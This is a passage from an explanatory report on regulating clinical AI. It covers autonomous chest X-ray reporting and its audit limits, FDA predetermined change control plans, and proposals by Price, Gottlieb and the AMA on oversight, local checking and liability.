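These rules work only if the hospital still has the staff to carry them out. The doctors can probably find time to approve orders again, but restarting the nurses' checks is harder if the hospital has since cut their posts. Managers should therefore count the cost of keeping enough staff for both before they claim any savings from the alert.

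### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some European hospitals can already use software at the sampled-review stage. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, makes a tool that writes the report for any chest X-ray it classifies as normal and removes that X-ray from the radiologists' list. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* explains that people regularly audit a sample of these reports. Hardian advises Oxipit on regulation, so this section uses the paper only to describe how the tool works, not as evidence of how well it performs.

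The best independent evidence is a 2023 study by Louis Plesner and colleagues, which tested the tool on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists had judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. The software flagged 1,090 of the abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and cleared 120 of the normal ones.

Despite that high sensitivity, 10 of the 130 X-rays that the software would have reported as normal were abnormal, and the researchers classed one of the 10 as critical. The radiologists' original reports, however, had identified only 72% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. The 72% figure is a somewhat unfair comparison, because radiologists may deliberately leave out minor findings. The software did well because it cleared an X-ray only when very little looked suspicious, so it would have saved radiologists from reading about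 one X-ray in 12.

The test used stored X-rays, so it could not show how autonomous reports would affect patients. In 2024 the same group tested a different product and found that the software's mistakes were more serious on average than the radiologists'. The researchers thought this was probably because a radiologist knows why the patient needed the X-ray. A hospital should therefore count serious misses separately instead of relying on the overall error rate.

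An audit would find such misses slowly. A hospital that takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year might let the software report 4,250 of them as normal. If the software missed a critical abnormality in one in 130 of these, as in the Danish test, there would be about 33 misses a year. That rate is based on a single case, so the true rate could be several times higher or much lower. An audit of a tenth of the reports would find about three of the 33. If the rate then doubled, the audit would have only about an even chance of detecting the increase within a year.

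Auditors who know that the software has called every X-ray in the sample normal may also look less carefully. The hospital could avoid this by mixing the sampled X-rays into the radiologists' ordinary list without marking them.

Because the audit is weak, the evidence from before launch matters more. Oxipit's tool has a European certificate in class IIb, the second-highest risk class for devices, so a notified body had to review it. Hardian Health argues that many manufacturers instead name a clinician as supervisor to keep their product in a lower class, and leave that clinician with the risk. It wants more manufacturers to gather enough evidence to claim that clinicians can rely on the output. Hardian would gain clients from this, but the incentive it describes is real. If a regulator asks for less evidence whenever a company promises supervision, the company has a reason to promise it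 even if no one will have time to supervise.

### Changes approved in advance

A company that updates its model every few months could spend much of its time waiting for clearance. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain future changes along with the original device, so the company can make them without another submission.

In its 2024 guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks companies to describe the changes they intend to make, set out a protocol for making them, and assess their benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests that a new version must pass and how users will learn about the update. The device's intended use must stay the same.

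The vendor of the invented alert might divide its changes like this:

| Could go in the plan | Would need a new submission |
|---|---|
| Retraining the same model on newer records | Using an alert for adults on children |
| Accepting results from a specified new laboratory machine | Predicting a condition other than sepsis |
| Adjusting the alert threshold within a stated range | Ordering antibiotics without a doctor |

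If a retrained version fails the agreed test, the vendor has to keep the old one. If the vendor wants an easier test, it has to ask the FDA. Under the plan, prior review thus still applies, but to the method for producing and testing new versions rather than to each new version.

If the plan's test allows each version's sensitivity to be up to 2 percentage points below the last one's, the alert's sensitivity could fall from 80% to 70% over five updates, with every version passing. As in monitoring, a fixed minimum would prevent this. Because the vendor runs the test itself, hospitals still need their own monitoring and need to know when the version has changed.

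Some people think the plans allow too little. Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, explains that the FDA designed its rules for static devices with specific uses. Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) complains that companies still have limited ability to update models or widen their uses without new submissions. It adds that some manufacturers have given up promising tools because of the cost of authorisation, while others design products to fall outside the FDA's authority. The complaint is more convincing about updates than about new uses, because an alert that works in adults may fail in children, and retraining it on adults' records would not reveal that.

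According to *AI as health care*, a review by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA's priorities for 2026 include finalising separate guidance on these plans for medical devices in general. Generative products will remain difficult, because a company cannot describe in advance a change its foundation-model supplier has not told it about. A plan could still commit the company to running fixed tests on any new version of the supplier's model.

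Paragon Health Institute proposes a cheaper check for devices that adapt their outputs to new data but are otherwise predictable. The manufacturer would periodically repeat the test it used for its original review, with the same data. This would reveal changes in the software, but not in the patients it is used on.

### Who checks, and who pays?

Staged release and change plans both depend on having somebody competent to do the checking. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the law professor Glenn Cohen says that checking is expensive, so only some hospitals can do it themselves, while central regulation may be too slow. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued recommendations that leave most of the work to individual hospitals. Cohen and his colleagues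 called these a good start but wanted changes to reduce the burden on small hospital systems.

In *Enabling collaborative governance of medical AI*, Price, Sendak and colleagues (2023) propose that health systems check AI locally with support from central regulators. To help a hospital with no data scientist, that support would have to include money or staff.

#### Price: test the software without the expert

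Nicholson Price's long-term plan relies much less on the clinician. As The Regulatory Review summarises it, the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI would test how systems perform with minimal clinician oversight, including in places with little medical expertise. After approval, experts would audit random samples of the output. Until this plan is in place, Price wants hospitals to give supervising clinicians clear, limited tasks, with training and support.

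Developers would spend more on testing before sale, and clinics would spend less on supervision afterwards. The test would also show what happens to patients when the supervisor is absent or accepts everything, which ordinary validation does not show. If the software is safe under those conditions, a hospital can treat a good supervisor as extra protection.

The strongest objection is that random audits may not find the faults that matter, particularly in the clinics Price most wants to help. Price himself writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that medical AI's errors often go unnoticed, and that a health system that does notice one has no obvious way to share the information widely. A clinic with no specialist may be unable to provide the confirmed diagnoses that an audit needs. If its AI produces 100 outputs a week and the clinic sends a tenth of them to outside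 experts, it would need 30 weeks without a harmful output in the sample to rule out a harmful-output rate above 1%.

A national audit service could partly solve this problem by pooling samples from many clinics. It would work best for X-rays and other images, because a remote expert can review the same images the software used. It would work less well when the answer depends on an examination that nobody at the clinic carried out.

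#### Gottlieb: separate rules for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, and that three experts who spoke to RAPS support him. In 2025 he argued in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that treating advanced analytical tools as devices could keep them out of electronic health records, where they could combine many kinds of data about a patient.

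These centres are a reasonable place to try lighter rules because they have the patients, records and specialists to run silent trials and confirm diagnoses. Hospitals already build many risk scores without a regulator's approval, so a separate framework could mean more review for some of these tools than they get now.

The main danger is that a centre would be judging its own product. Its managers may have spent years and a lot of money on a model, its researchers may want to publish a success, and the committee that reviews the model may include their colleagues. Duke's staff found and fixed faults in their own record-search tool, which shows that internal checking can work, but not how a centre would treat a fault that threatened the whole project. Congress could reduce this conflict by requiring centres to use reviewers from another institution and to publish their monitoring results.

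Separate rules would also do little for hospitals that cannot build their own models. A model that worked at the centre would have to be tested again elsewhere. Even the centres have trouble with the cost. AAMC, which represents US medical schools and academic health systems, told the health department that uncertain reimbursement and unclear returns were significant obstacles to using AI, and recommended a framework for new ways to pay for it.

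#### The AMA: authority that software has to earn

The American Medical Association wants oversight to match the risk. In October 2026 it published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, a healthcare provider would ask what the software does, what evidence shows it can do this and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under what oversight, and who is accountable. Providers would revisit the evidence and the oversight as results came in. The framework's central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", which is close to the reasoning behind staged release.

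The framework is not binding, and it lets each provider set its own numerical thresholds. Two hospitals could both follow it, yet one could require 30 successful cases and the other 3,000 before letting the same software act alone.

A deeper objection is that the AMA's other policies limit how much authority software can be given, however well it performs. In June 2026 AMA delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, with physician oversight whenever it is used in patient care. If that rule applies regardless of the evidence, a doctor must oversee even a system that performs better alone than with a doctor. The AMA represents the doctors who would do the supervising, so it has a stake in whether supervision is required. Its caution is easier to defend for treatment decisions than for normal chest X-rays, where researchers can compare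 the software directly with radiologists.

NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that in November 2026 AMA delegates backed laws to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. The delegates also want the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. These changes would give vendors a stronger reason to test their products and remove some of the pressure on doctors to accept doubtful advice.

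It would help less with missed cases. A court might not consider the sepsis alert defective, since its stated sensitivity allows for some misses. The proposed protection might not apply to the doctor either, because the software made no recommendation for the doctor to reject. The patient's family could still sue the doctor.
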